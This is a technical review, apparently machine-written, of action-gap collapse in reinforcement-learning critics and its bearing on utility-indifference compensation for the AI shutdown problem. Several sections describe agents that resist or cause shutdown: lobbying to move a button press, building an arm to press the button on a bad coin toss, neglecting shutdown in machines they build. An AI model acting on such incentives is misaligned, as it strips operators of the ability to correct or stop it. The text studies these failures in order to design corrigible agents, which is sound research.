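# Action-gap collapse in approximate critics and its effect on indifference compensation

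## Value estimates, action gaps and compensation for shutdown

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Many such agents learn to estimate how much reward will follow each available action, and take the action with the highest estimate. When two actions are worth almost the same, the errors in these estimates can be larger than the difference the agent needs to detect.

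The same difficulty affects utility indifference, a proposal from AI safety research. An indifferent agent receives extra reward at shutdown to make up for the reward it loses by stopping, so it has no reason to resist the off switch or to press it. This compensation is the difference between two values, and an agent that has to learn those values will compute it from two estimates.

### Values and how an agent learns them

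The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy π picks an action in every state. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight, so a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines state value, action value and advantage. The state value V(s) is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Under an optimal policy, V(s) equals the largest action value in s, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage. V and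 Q written without a policy denote these optimal values.

The optimal values satisfy an equation that ties each state to the states that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the states that may come next, and b runs over the actions available there. The right-hand side also gives a way to compute the values. Starting from any table of guesses, we compute the right-hand side for every entry and write the results back into the table. This update is the Bellman operator. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth, and the table converges on the true values. The greedy policy for the true values, which takes the action with the highest Q in each state, is optimal.

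One of Murphy's examples is a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, where the only reward is 1 for entering the lower exit. From the middle square with γ = 0.9, moving down leads to the reward on the second step, so its action value is 0.9. Moving up adds two steps, so its value is 0.9³, or 0.729. If γ rises to 1, both actions are worth exactly 1, because the agent can always turn round and reach the lower exit later, so it can no longer use the values to choose a direction.

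A table works for a corridor but not for a state that combines many features, since thirty yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion states. Agents in such settings use function approximation, representing values with a limited set of shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The learned function is called the critic, and the agent improves it from samples. In the simplest scheme, the agent runs from state s, adds up the discounted reward G that it received, and moves its estimate of V(s) a small fraction of the way towards G. Because the parameters are shared, adjusting the estimate at one state also changes the estimates at others, so the critic cannot fit every state and action independently and some error usually remains.

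### The action gap

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the action gap of a state as the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. If the true values are 100.0 and 99.9 and the critic can be off by 0.5 on either, it may return 99.6 and 100.3, and the greedy policy then takes the worse action.

This critic is good by most standards, with an error of half a per cent of the value. However, the accuracy needed to choose the right action depends on the gap, which is only 0.1. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with two actions, the greedy choice is correct once both errors are smaller than half the gap, and further accuracy in that state does not improve it. In the example, half the gap is 0.05, a tenth of the critic's error. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the same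 factor of two in a setting with neural networks, where a disturbance in the scores can change the greedy action only if the state's gap is at most twice the size of the disturbance. An error of 0.5 could therefore change the greedy action in any state with a gap of up to 1.

If the critic overrates both actions by 0.5, it still ranks them correctly, because only a difference between the two errors can reverse the order. Action-gap collapse occurs when the gap is so small relative to the critic's error that the critic no longer ranks the actions reliably. The damage to a single decision may be slight. Farahmand points out that when the gap is negligible, so is the loss from choosing the wrong action, which here is 0.1 out of 100.

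### Shutdown as a choice between two values

An agent that maximises expected reward will usually expect more reward if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent without this reason. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

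Researchers still disagree about how worrying that is. Thorstad argues that an agent may treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. He also argues that, without further assumptions about what agents believe and care about, the theorem does not show that catastrophic cases are hard. If an agent does satisfy Thornley's assumptions, the theorem leaves designers only a narrow target, the point at which the agent has no preference either way about shutdown.

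A fixed reward for shutting down is a poor way to hit that point. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent that acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make the press less likely. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to make the press more likely, and might even deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press the button. They note that the payoff need only be close to the balance point when manipulation requires a large sacrifice, and must be closer as that sacrifice shrinks.

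*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows the balance point in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until the public presses a button, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. In any step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or a later press. Holtman varied what the agent earns for each electric car after the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. At 2.0, where it can earn the same from production before and after the press, it did not lobby.

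### Armstrong's construction

Utility indifference replaces the hand-set payoff with a correction computed from the agent's own utilities. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced it with a story about an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person who can blow it up with a detonator. A capable AI that meant to defect would first disable the detonator. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do so, and the detonator would still work. People could make the AI indifferent in this way without understanding its utility function, as long as they could access and change it.

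The construction takes an event X with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement wired to the explosives: X = 1 sets them off and X = 0 does not. Let E be a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Call the worlds in E where X = 1 E₁, and those where X = 0 E₀. For any set of worlds S, U(S) is the expected utility given that S happens, that is, the average of the utility u over S, with each world weighted by its probability. Armstrong leaves u alone everywhere except in E₁, where the new utility v is

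v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The two branches then have equal expected utility:

Average of v over E₁ = average of u over E₁ − U(E₁) + U(E₀), because the two added terms are constants.

The average of u over E₁ is U(E₁), so this equals U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀).

In E₀ nothing has changed, so the average of v over E₀ is also U(E₀).

If the worlds with an explosion average 10 and those without average 70, every explosion world gains the same 60, so the agent's ranking among them does not change. Armstrong also proves that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X = 1.

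Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to an event that the agent might predict, because if the agent works out in advance that one outcome is impossible, the average over that branch becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong also warns that people are unlikely to be able to sort all possible worlds into sets with a shared history, and that leaving the job to the AI is potentially dangerous. Coarse sorting is acceptable, however, because an agent that cannot yet tell two histories apart can apply one correction to both, based on their joint averages, and refine it later. People can use the same result as a check, since the two branches should come out equal for any grouping they can identify.

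Soares and colleagues apply the idea to the shutdown button. After the agent's first action a, the amount added in the event of a press is

f(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses)

The first term is a bonus that removes the agent's incentive to prevent the press, and subtracting the second term removes its incentive to cause one. With this correction, the agent would not give up any normal utility merely to change the probability of a press.

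The method can fail even when the value estimates are exact. The compensation depends on what happens when nobody presses the shutdown button, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the unpressed cases are then all heads and the compensation makes tails worth 10 as well. The agent also has no reason to put resources into making the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. Holtman attributes this second failure partly to a model in which the reward function sits outside the world and nothing can alter it, and constructs an agent that does protect its shutdown behaviour in a large class of simulated worlds.

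### The compensation as a difference of two values

The 2010 version deals in utilities of whole worlds. A blog post by Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, restates it in the terms of reinforcement learning. An agent has reward function R₀ and follows policy π₀, and its operators want to switch it to reward function R₁ and policy π₁. The payment that gives it no reason to resist the switch or bring it about is

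C = V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁)

V(R₀|π₀) replaces U(E₀) and is the reward the agent expects, measured by R₀, if it continues with π₀. V(R₁|π₁) replaces U(E₁) and is the reward it expects, measured by R₁, if the switch goes through and it follows π₁. For shutdown, R₁ is whatever reward the designers attach to stopping safely. The compensation term C is zero if the operators change only the policy and the agent's estimates do not depend on the policy it follows, because the two values are then equal.

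V in this formula is the agent's own valuation. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the agent knows the true model of its world, but add that if its model is mistaken, the designer should compute everything in the agent's model rather than the true one. The agent weighs its options by its own estimates, so compensation that balances those estimates leaves it indifferent even if both are wrong. They prove that, with exact values, the agent acts optimally for the old reward up to the switch and for the new one after it.

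However, they also note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the payment, so it has no incentive to keep the arrangement intact. They suggest multiplying the second value by 1 − ε for some small ε, which leaves the agent slightly better off with the payment than without it. This remedy relies on a difference in value that is small by design, and ordinary errors in the critic may obscure it.

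The agent in Holtman's factory computes a correction of the same form when the button is pressed. With this correction, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power in the comparison, including one at which a single lobbying action could move the button press by five steps. But this agent does not learn. It searches every possible future using a perfect model of its small universe, so both values in the difference are correct up to rounding.

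A reinforcement learner instead estimates values with a critic, and small differences between those values matter in two places. Both terms of C are estimates, and their errors need not cancel when the agent subtracts one from the other. The values of leaving the button alone and interfering with it are also close, because exact compensation removes every reason to prefer one to the other except what the agent loses by interfering, which in the factory is one car in ten. What does an agent do when it has learned both values and the difference between them is small compared with their errors?

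## How differences between action values become too small to fit

The gap between two actions' values may be small because the choice between them matters little. It may also be small because the agent acts so often that no single action lasts long enough to have much effect, even though the actions together determine most of the reward. Controllers for robots, vehicles and financial trading often work this way.

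### Short time steps

Consider an agent that picks an action, holds it for h seconds and then picks again. Action a earns reward at a rate of r(s, a) per second and moves the state with velocity F(s, a). Let γ now be the discount for a full second, so that the discount for one step is γʰ. For small h this is close to 1 − βh, where β is minus the natural logarithm of γ. The action value then has three parts:

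- The reward earned during the step is r(s, a)h.
- The state moves to about s + F(s, a)h, and the value there is about V(s) + h ∇V(s)·F(s, a). The gradient ∇V(s) is the slope of V in each direction in which the state can move.
- Discounting takes off about βhV(s).

Adding them up, and leaving out terms that shrink faster than h, gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = h [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) − βV(s) ]

The terms in the bracket do not shrink with h, so halving the step halves the difference between Q and V. V does not shrink, because it approaches the discounted reward of the underlying continuous process. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves both results for smooth value functions. As h goes to zero, every action in a state comes to have the same value as the state, so in the limit Q contains no information about which action is better.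 *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) gives the same scaling for systems whose motion is partly random.

Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0.9 per second and have the same effect on the state, and β is 0.01. An agent that always takes the better action has a V of 1/0.01, or 100. If it decides once a second, the gap is 0.1, as in the earlier example of a critic with an error of 0.5. If it decides sixty times a second, the two actions earn 0.0167 and 0.0150 before the next decision. The gap is then 0.0017, or 1 part in 60,000 of V, and an error of 0.5 is 300 times as large. Taking the worse action at every step would still lower V from 100 to 90.

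This calculation keeps the number of seconds the agent looks ahead the same at any step rate. If the designer instead left the discount per step at 0.99, the agent would look about 100 steps ahead, which is less than two seconds at sixty steps a second. V would shrink along with the gap and their ratio would stay steady, but the agent would ignore almost everything beyond those two seconds.

The designer could also choose longer steps, at the expense of some control. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) describes controllers that choose a new stretch of trajectory every 32 milliseconds. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a poor decision, but it also adds decisions to each episode, which makes it harder to tell which ones led to the reward. When the researchers lengthened the stretches to 128 milliseconds, their own controller kept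 most of its performance, while the others lost more.

The derivation assumes that V is smooth. Tallec and colleagues describe an exception, in which a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright. From some states the motor can push it straight up, and from others it must first swing it back and forth. V jumps at the boundary between these sets of states, so the choice of action there matters however short the time step is. A shutdown button should be another exception, since pressing it immediately moves the agent to a state with a different future. Without compensation, the gap between the values of pressing and not pressing would not shrink with h. Exact compensation removes this jump in value and leaves only the small loss from interfering.

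### Q-learning with shrinking steps

Q-learning is the standard way to learn action values from samples. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994) tested Q-learning on a simulated missile chasing a plane in two dimensions. The state was the position and velocity of both craft, and the actions were their accelerations. The score for each step was the squared distance between the craft plus the missile's squared acceleration, minus twice the plane's squared acceleration, all multiplied by the length of the step. The missile minimised this score and the plane maximised it.

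The researchers could calculate the optimal policy numerically, so they measured error as the squared distance between the learned policy weights and the optimal ones. They used time steps of 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005, trained for 40,000 steps with each, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They compared ordinary Q-learning, a residual-gradient version that performs true gradient descent on the squared error in the Bellman equation, and a residual-gradient version of advantage updating. Advantage updating is Baird's remedy, which learns the advantage separately and divides it by the length of the time step. Without the residual gradient, advantage updating was too unstable to give any results.

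The error of both kinds of Q-learning grew as the steps became shorter. Advantage updating had the lowest error at every step length, even though the researchers tuned the learning rate for each Q-learning run and used a single untuned rate for advantage updating. At short steps, one form of Q-learning did best with a learning rate of zero, so any training made it worse. The paper's text attributes this to ordinary Q-learning, but its list of learning rates shows it for the residual-gradient version at the two shortest steps. In runs of several million steps, the weights of ordinary Q-learning grew without limit, even after the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold. Residual-gradient Q-learning never improved on its random starting weights, while advantage updating found the correct policy.

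Every run had the same number of steps, so the runs with the shortest steps covered only 2 units of simulated time, compared with 2,000 for those with the longest. This may account for some of the extra error, but advantage updating still learned from equally short runs. The game had no randomness, so noisy data cannot explain the failure. Limited critic capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because advantage updating reached the correct policy with simple quadratic functions.

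Tallec and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern with neural networks. They ran DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks at several step lengths, with five runs per setting. On two walking or running tasks, performance fell as the steps became shorter. On the pendulum, performance became more variable as training went on. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, random variation between runs hid any effect.

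### Noise in the samples

In most environments, the same action in the same state can have different results. As the time step gets shorter, this noise shrinks more slowly than the gap between action values. Over a step of h seconds, random disturbances typically move the state by an amount proportional to √h, while the effect of the action is proportional to h.

Suppose noise changes the value of the state by a standard deviation of 1 over one second, and the two actions still earn 1 and 0.9 per second. At one decision per second, the noise in a single sample is ten times the gap, so the agent must average 100 samples of an action to bring the noise down to the size of the gap. At sixty decisions per second, the noise is 0.13 and the gap is 0.0017, so the agent needs 6,000 samples. Either way, it needs 100 seconds of experience. Acting faster therefore need not hurt an agent that can make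 full use of every sample, but it does hurt an agent with a fixed number of samples.

A short time step also hurts an agent that learns from one step at a time. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (Cheng, Guo and Zhang, 2025) analyses the usual update, which compares the value of a state with the reward and value one step later. As the time step h shrinks, the average update shrinks towards zero. Dividing the update by h keeps its average size constant, but its variance then grows in proportion to 1/h. If the agent instead compares values a fixed time apart, with many short steps in between, the average update does not vanish and its variance stays bounded.

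Their experiments used a pendulum and three simulated robots, with random forces added to the motion. DDPG and SAC, another widely used method, performed reasonably well at the standard settings and much worse with shorter time steps and stronger noise. Training DDPG on several steps at once helped only partly. The researchers attribute the remaining weakness to stored sequences whose later actions came from an earlier policy.

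Rescaling the difference between actions does not remove the noise. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a critic in which the difference between actions stays the same size at every step length. In one test, where the best possible policy scored 2, the policy learned from 2,000 samples fell short by an average of 0.003 with steps of 0.02 and 0.817 with steps of 0.0001. With 10,000 samples, the best step length tried was 0.3, which is fairly long. The sampling error in the paper's bound depends on the total time observed (the number of samples multiplied by the step length), as in the 100-second example.

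An agent might avoid the problem by learning with long steps, where the gaps are large, and acting with short ones. Yao and colleagues tried this on the cart and pole, with training data in which each action lasted about 0.12 seconds. A policy based on ordinary action values kept the pole up for an average of 5.4 seconds when it acted at the training interval, but only 3.2 seconds when it acted a hundred times as often. An ordinary action value describes holding an action for one training step, so it need not rank actions correctly over a much shorter step. With the same change, the policy from the rescaled critic improved from 1.2 to 8.9 seconds.

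### Gaps between return distributions

An action value is the average discounted reward that follows an action, so two actions with nearly equal values could have quite different reward distributions. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution, called the return distribution, so the agent may still detect this difference.

Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the return distributions of different actions remain distinguishable when the time steps are short. They define the gap in a state as the smallest Wasserstein distance between the return distributions of any two actions. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Some other measures, such as total variation distance, would be misleading here. If one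 action always returns h and another always returns 0, the total variation distance is 1 however small h becomes, because the two distributions never overlap. The Wasserstein distance is h, the same as the ordinary gap.

They prove four results about an agent that holds an action for time h and then follows its policy:

- The gap between distributions is at least as large as the gap between average values.
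- If rewards are bounded, it still shrinks to zero as h does.
- In some environments, it shrinks no faster than √h.
- If the time horizon is finite and rewards do not change too abruptly between states, it shrinks at least as fast as √h.

When h is 1/10,000, √h is 1/100, so the distributions can remain much easier to tell apart than their averages. This helps only an agent whose objective depends on more than the average, such as the risk of a poor outcome. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the difference between the averages is what matters, and it still shrinks in proportion to h, while the spread around it shrinks only as √h.

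In one of their simulations, an agent earns reward at a rate equal to its position for 10 units of time. One action leaves its position unchanged, and the other moves it at an average speed of 10, with random motion added. If the agent starts at zero, takes the moving action for time h and then stays put, it ends up at about 10h on average, with a standard deviation of √h. It collects reward at that position for nearly all of the 10 units, so its return has an average of about 100h and a standard deviation of about 10√h. At h = 0.01 both are 1. At h = 0.0001 the average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantage of moving is a tenth of the standard deviation.

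Dividing everything by h holds the average at 100 but lets the spread grow without limit, whereas dividing by √h holds the spread steady while the average shrinks. Wiltzer and colleagues compared learning algorithms that use each divisor in simulated option trading, with ten random seeds and market models fitted to ten stocks. The algorithm that divides by √h earned the most at all but the two lowest trading frequencies, and came close to the best at those two. The three algorithms that estimated the average advantage divided by h behaved almost identically, and their results were inconsistent and sometimes poor.

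At 35 decisions per second, a standard distributional method, which does no rescaling, could barely distinguish between the two actions in the starting state, even though one of them ended the episode with a return of zero, the lowest possible. The researchers suggest that √h did well because the steps were still long enough for the shrinking averages to remain usable. This result may not extend to much higher frequencies.

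### The share of the fitting loss that depends on the action

A gap can disappear even when the steps are long and the data contain no noise. A critic usually learns by minimising the mean squared difference between its estimates and a set of targets. Suppose that the targets vary across states with a standard deviation of 100, so their variance is 10,000. In every state there are two actions whose values differ by 1, and the agent takes each of them half of the time. The choice of action then moves the target up or down by 0.5, which adds a variance of 0.25:

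0.25 / 10,000 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

A critic that gives both actions the average of their values would explain 99.9975% of the variance and contain no information about which action is better. A critic that explains 99.99% leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, which is four times the variance due to the action, so a score that high is not evidence that the critic has learned anything about the actions.

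More generally, if the gap is g, the standard deviation across states is σ and the agent takes one of the actions a fraction p of the time, the action accounts for a share of about

p(1 − p)g² / σ²

The gap's share of the variance falls further when the agent mostly takes the action it currently prefers. If it takes the other one only 5% of the time, p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.0475 and the share drops to less than 0.0005%. The share also depends on the square of the gap, so going from one decision per second to sixty divides the gap by 60 and the share by 3,600.

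The critic can still learn the gap when its share is small. If one parameter represents only the difference between the two actions, setting it correctly lowers the loss, and with enough clean data the fit will find the correct value. The critic may lose the gap when it has to use the same parameters for the action and for details of the state. An adjustment that improves the fit across states by 1% of their variance lowers the loss by 100, which outweighs losing the 0.25 available from the action. Training may also stop before the critic has fitted such a small component.

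Yao and colleagues note that a small average error can hide a large overestimate for an action that rarely appears in the data, which may lead a greedy policy to choose that action. Their bound on the resulting loss is tighter when the data cover all the actions well, but it falls more slowly as the data improve when there are many state or action dimensions.

### Accurate values with inaccurate slopes

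An agent that knows how each action moves the state could also learn V alone and calculate the advantages from it, but an accurate V does not guarantee accurate advantages. *Statistical guarantees for continuous-time policy evaluation* (Mou, 2025) identifies the accuracy this calculation requires.

Take the case in which the reward rate depends only on the state, and let F̄(s) be the average velocity of the state under the agent's policy. The bracket in the formula for Q − V is the advantage per second. Averaged over the actions the policy takes, it must be zero, because V is the average of Q. Subtracting this average from the bracket for action a cancels the reward and the discounting, and leaves

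advantage of a per second = ∇V(s) · (F(s, a) − F̄(s))

Random motion that is the same for every action also cancels. Because the level of V has cancelled, the advantage depends only on the slope of V and on how differently the action moves the state.

If the agent puts its estimate of V into this formula, the error in the advantage comes from the error in the gradient of V. Mou proves a bound for systems in which the action is added to the velocity. The mean squared error of the advantage is at most D² times the sum of the mean squared errors for V and its gradient, where D is the largest distance between two actions. The term for V makes the bound looser than necessary, because adding a constant to V does not change any advantage.

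Suppose the state is a position s on a line and its true value is s, so the agent should move right. One critic estimates s + 50. It is wrong by 50 everywhere, but its slope is correct, so it still ranks moving right above moving left. Another estimates s + 0.01 sin(1000s). Its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. The slope is negative at about 47% of positions, where the formula favours moving left.

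Step length determines whether the ripple matters. If a step moves the agent a distance d left or right, the true values of the two actions differ by 2d. The ripple can change this difference by at most 0.02, so the second critic ranks the actions correctly whenever d is more than 0.01. With shorter steps, the same critic may rank them wrongly and be useless to the agent.

The slope can be learned from data. Mou analyses a standard least-squares method that fits V to one recorded run of a fixed policy, and shows that the combined error in V and its gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the run. This rate does not worsen as observations become more frequent. The result requires smooth functions, random motion in every direction, and a run that is long enough for the process to mix and for the number of functions being fitted.

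For continuous actions, Blanchet and colleagues connect errors of this kind to the reward that the agent loses. Let e be the error in the slope of Q as the action varies, measured at the action the agent chooses. Under their conditions, the loss from one step is at most

e² / (2hm)

where m describes how sharply the value falls, per unit of time, as the action moves away from the best one. An episode of length T has T/h steps. If e stays the same as h shrinks, the bound for the whole episode grows as 1/h². If e shrinks in proportion to h, so that e = ch, the bound is Tc²/(2m) at every step length. Short steps are therefore harmless in this analysis as long as the critic's errors across actions shrink as fast as the differences between the actions.

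Blanchet and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm that first learns how actions move the state and then calculates the critic from that model. An error in the estimated velocity affects a single step in proportion to the step length h, so the error in comparing two actions shrinks along with the gap between their values. The total reward lost over K episodes then grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of K. The constants in this bound do not depend on the step length, although they can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The algorithm requires the reward function and the form of the equations of motion. A critic fitted directly to sampled returns has neither, and nothing in the fitting makes its errors shrink as the step gets shorter.

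## When estimation errors change the chosen action

When the gap between two actions' values is small, an agent following an inaccurate critic is more likely to choose the worse action, but it loses less reward by doing so. Farahmand combined these two effects in a theorem about the total reward such an agent loses.

### Farahmand's theorem

The theorem covers environments with two actions in each state. Let ε be the largest error in the critic's action values. The greedy choice is correct when the errors are below half the action gap, so the agent can choose wrongly only in states where the gap is at most 2ε, and each wrong choice loses at most 2ε in value.

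The total depends on how common small gaps are. Farahmand assumes a margin condition, under which, for every t above 0,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c t^ζ

The probability is over the states that an optimal policy visits in the long run, and c and ζ are constants that describe the environment. A larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. With c = 1 and ζ = 0 the condition holds in every environment, so it provides no information. The theorem is then

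average loss ≤ C c (2ε)^(1+ζ)

where the loss is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the agent's greedy policy, and C is a constant explained below.

Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that c and ζ are both 1. With ε = 0.1, the agent can choose wrongly in at most 20% of states and lose at most 0.2 in each, so it loses at most 0.04 per decision on average. With ε = 0.01, the figures are 2% and 0.02, so the average loss is at most 0.0004. Reducing the error tenfold therefore reduces the bound a hundredfold. Earlier analyses ignored gaps, and their bounds fell only in proportion to the error.

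The proof starts from the fact that the loss in a state is the loss from the current choice plus γ times the expected loss in the next state. Applying this repeatedly turns the total loss into a discounted sum of losses from single choices. A single choice causes a loss only if the gap is between 0 and 2ε, so the average loss per choice, over the states that an optimal policy visits, is at most 2ε × c(2ε)^ζ.

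The factor C is needed because the agent follows its own policy and may visit different states from the optimal policy. For any policy, each future step has a largest factor by which that policy makes a state more common than it is under the optimal policy. C is the discounted sum of these factors for the policy with the largest sum. If the agent can reach states that the optimal policy never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

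C is also at least 1/(1 − γ), so it grows when the agent makes more decisions over the same horizon. This is how tiny losses from individual choices added up to 10 in the earlier example with sixty decisions a second.

These results use the largest error anywhere, which may be far above the average. Farahmand also proves a version that replaces ε with the root-mean-square error and has exponent 2(1 + ζ)/(2 + ζ). When ζ = 1, this exponent is 4/3 instead of 2.

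Farahmand illustrates the effect with a random walk along a chain of 500 states, where γ is 0.95 and very few states have an action gap close to zero. After k applications of the Bellman operator, the largest error had fallen in proportion to 0.95ᵏ, and the loss roughly in proportion to 0.95 to the power 1.85k. By the time the error had fallen to a tenth of its initial value, the loss had fallen to about a seventieth. The calculation used no sampled data or function approximation, so the only errors came from stopping early.

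### More actions and learned critics

In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) extend the result to any finite number of actions and to critics trained on a fixed dataset. They define the gap as the difference in value between the best action and the next-best action that isn't tied with it. If the number of states is finite, there is a smallest non-zero gap, and the agent always chooses a best action once its estimation errors are below half that gap. In this finite-state case, the expected loss falls exponentially with the amount of data.

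For continuous states, they prove that ζ is 1 if the optimal action values are linear in a set of features and the states are not too concentrated in any region of feature space. They expect ζ = 1 to be typical in other cases too, but leave the proof to future work. Under their assumptions, the error of a linear critic falls as 1/√n with n samples, so the loss should fall as 1/n.

They tested this in a simulated environment with a two-dimensional state, two actions and a linear critic, training on 64 to 512 samples with 70 repetitions at each size. On a log-log plot of loss against sample size n, the slope was −0.96, close to the −1 that corresponds to 1/n and well away from the −0.5 of older theory. The critic could represent the true values exactly, which a neural network in a complex environment may not be able to do.

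When the actions themselves are continuous, there is usually no gap at all, because actions very close to the best one are worth almost as much. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, replace the gap with three exponents:

- p describes how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. For a smooth peak, p is 2.
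- q describes how smoothly the critic's error varies between nearby actions. If the error can jump from one action to the next, q is 0.
- m describes how common it is for the value to fall only weakly around the best action. It is larger when such states are more common.

If the critic's error falls as 1/√n, the best guarantee is that the loss falls as n^(−r), where r is the smaller of p/(2(p − q)) and (m + 1)/(2m). One borderline case adds a logarithmic factor. With p = 2 and m = 1, the loss falls as 1/n if q = 1 but only as 1/√n if q = 0. Two critics with the same largest error can therefore lead to very different losses, depending on whether they make similar errors for similar actions.

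### Ties and the tightness of the bound

Farahmand's margin condition excludes states where the gap is exactly zero. These ties add nothing to the loss, because either action is optimal, so an environment can have ties in most of its states without weakening the bound. But the loss measures only reward, and when compensation makes two actions equal in value to an agent, its operators may still care a great deal which one it takes.

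Ties are harder to handle while the critic is still learning. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* analyses agents that learn only state values and score each action by predicting the state it leads to. During training, the agent computes its targets with a frozen copy of its critic, and the analysis uses that copy's values to measure the loss from a wrong choice. The paper's main margin condition applies to the action gaps under the copy, including ties. If the condition holds with a positive exponent for gaps of every size, ties must have probability zero.

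The paper also gives a version that allows ties in the optimal values. Let τ be their probability, d the largest difference between the copy's action values and the optimal ones, and ε the error in the agent's scores. If the gaps that are not ties satisfy a margin condition with constants c and ζ, the average loss from one decision is at most

2ε [ τ + c(2ε + 2d)^ζ ]

If τ is zero and d shrinks along with ε, the bound falls as ε^(1+ζ), as in Farahmand's theorem. If τ is positive, the bound loses this faster rate because the term 2ετ falls only in proportion to ε. Two actions that tie in the optimal values may differ slightly in the frozen copy, so choosing the lower-valued one counts as a loss under the copy's values even though it loses no real reward.

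An example in the same paper shows that the exponent 1 + ζ cannot be improved for a single decision. In every state, the critic underestimates the value of the better action by ε and overestimates the other by ε, so the agent chooses wrongly whenever the gap is below 2ε. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the agent's average loss is 0.02, half the bound of 0.04. The example does not show whether the bound for a whole run is equally tight.

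Another construction shows that more training need not help if the error in the scores persists. Suppose γ is 0.9, the scores can be off by 0.09, and the agent has to make two choices in a row:

- At the second choice, the actions lead one step later to final rewards of 1 and 0.801. Their values are 0.9 and 0.721, so the gap is 0.179, just under twice the error, and the agent picks the worse one.
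- Because the agent learns from the actions it takes, its critic comes to value this state at 0.721.
- At the first choice, the agent can go to this state or take another route with a final reward of 0.802. The other route now looks slightly better, so the agent takes it.

The agent loses 0.81 × 0.198, or about 0.16, in every episode, discounted to the start. The error at the second choice has caused a mistake at the first, even though the scores there may be perfectly accurate given what the critic has learned.

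### Small gaps or unequal gaps

Many researchers blame small action gaps when an agent with a low discount factor fails to learn. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested this explanation in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied low discount factors because these sometimes lead to a better policy. For example, if a task has a time limit, an agent with a high discount factor may pursue a large reward that it has no time to collect.

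The test environment was a chain of 50 states with a positive reward at the left end, a negative reward at the right end and no reward in between. The agent chose to move left or right, and with some probability it moved the other way. Moving left was optimal in every state at every discount factor. The critic used tile coding, in which each feature is active for a block of neighbouring states and the estimate is the sum of the active features' weights. The blocks were 1, 2, 3 or 5 states wide, and a width of 1 is equivalent to a table. The blocks overlapped so that the critic could represent any set of values exactly.

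The researchers updated every state and action in repeated sweeps, which removed any effect of exploration. A policy scored 1 if it moved left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise. The table worked at every discount factor. With wider blocks, performance dropped sharply below a certain discount factor, and this threshold rose with block width. The drop persisted after 100,000 sweeps.

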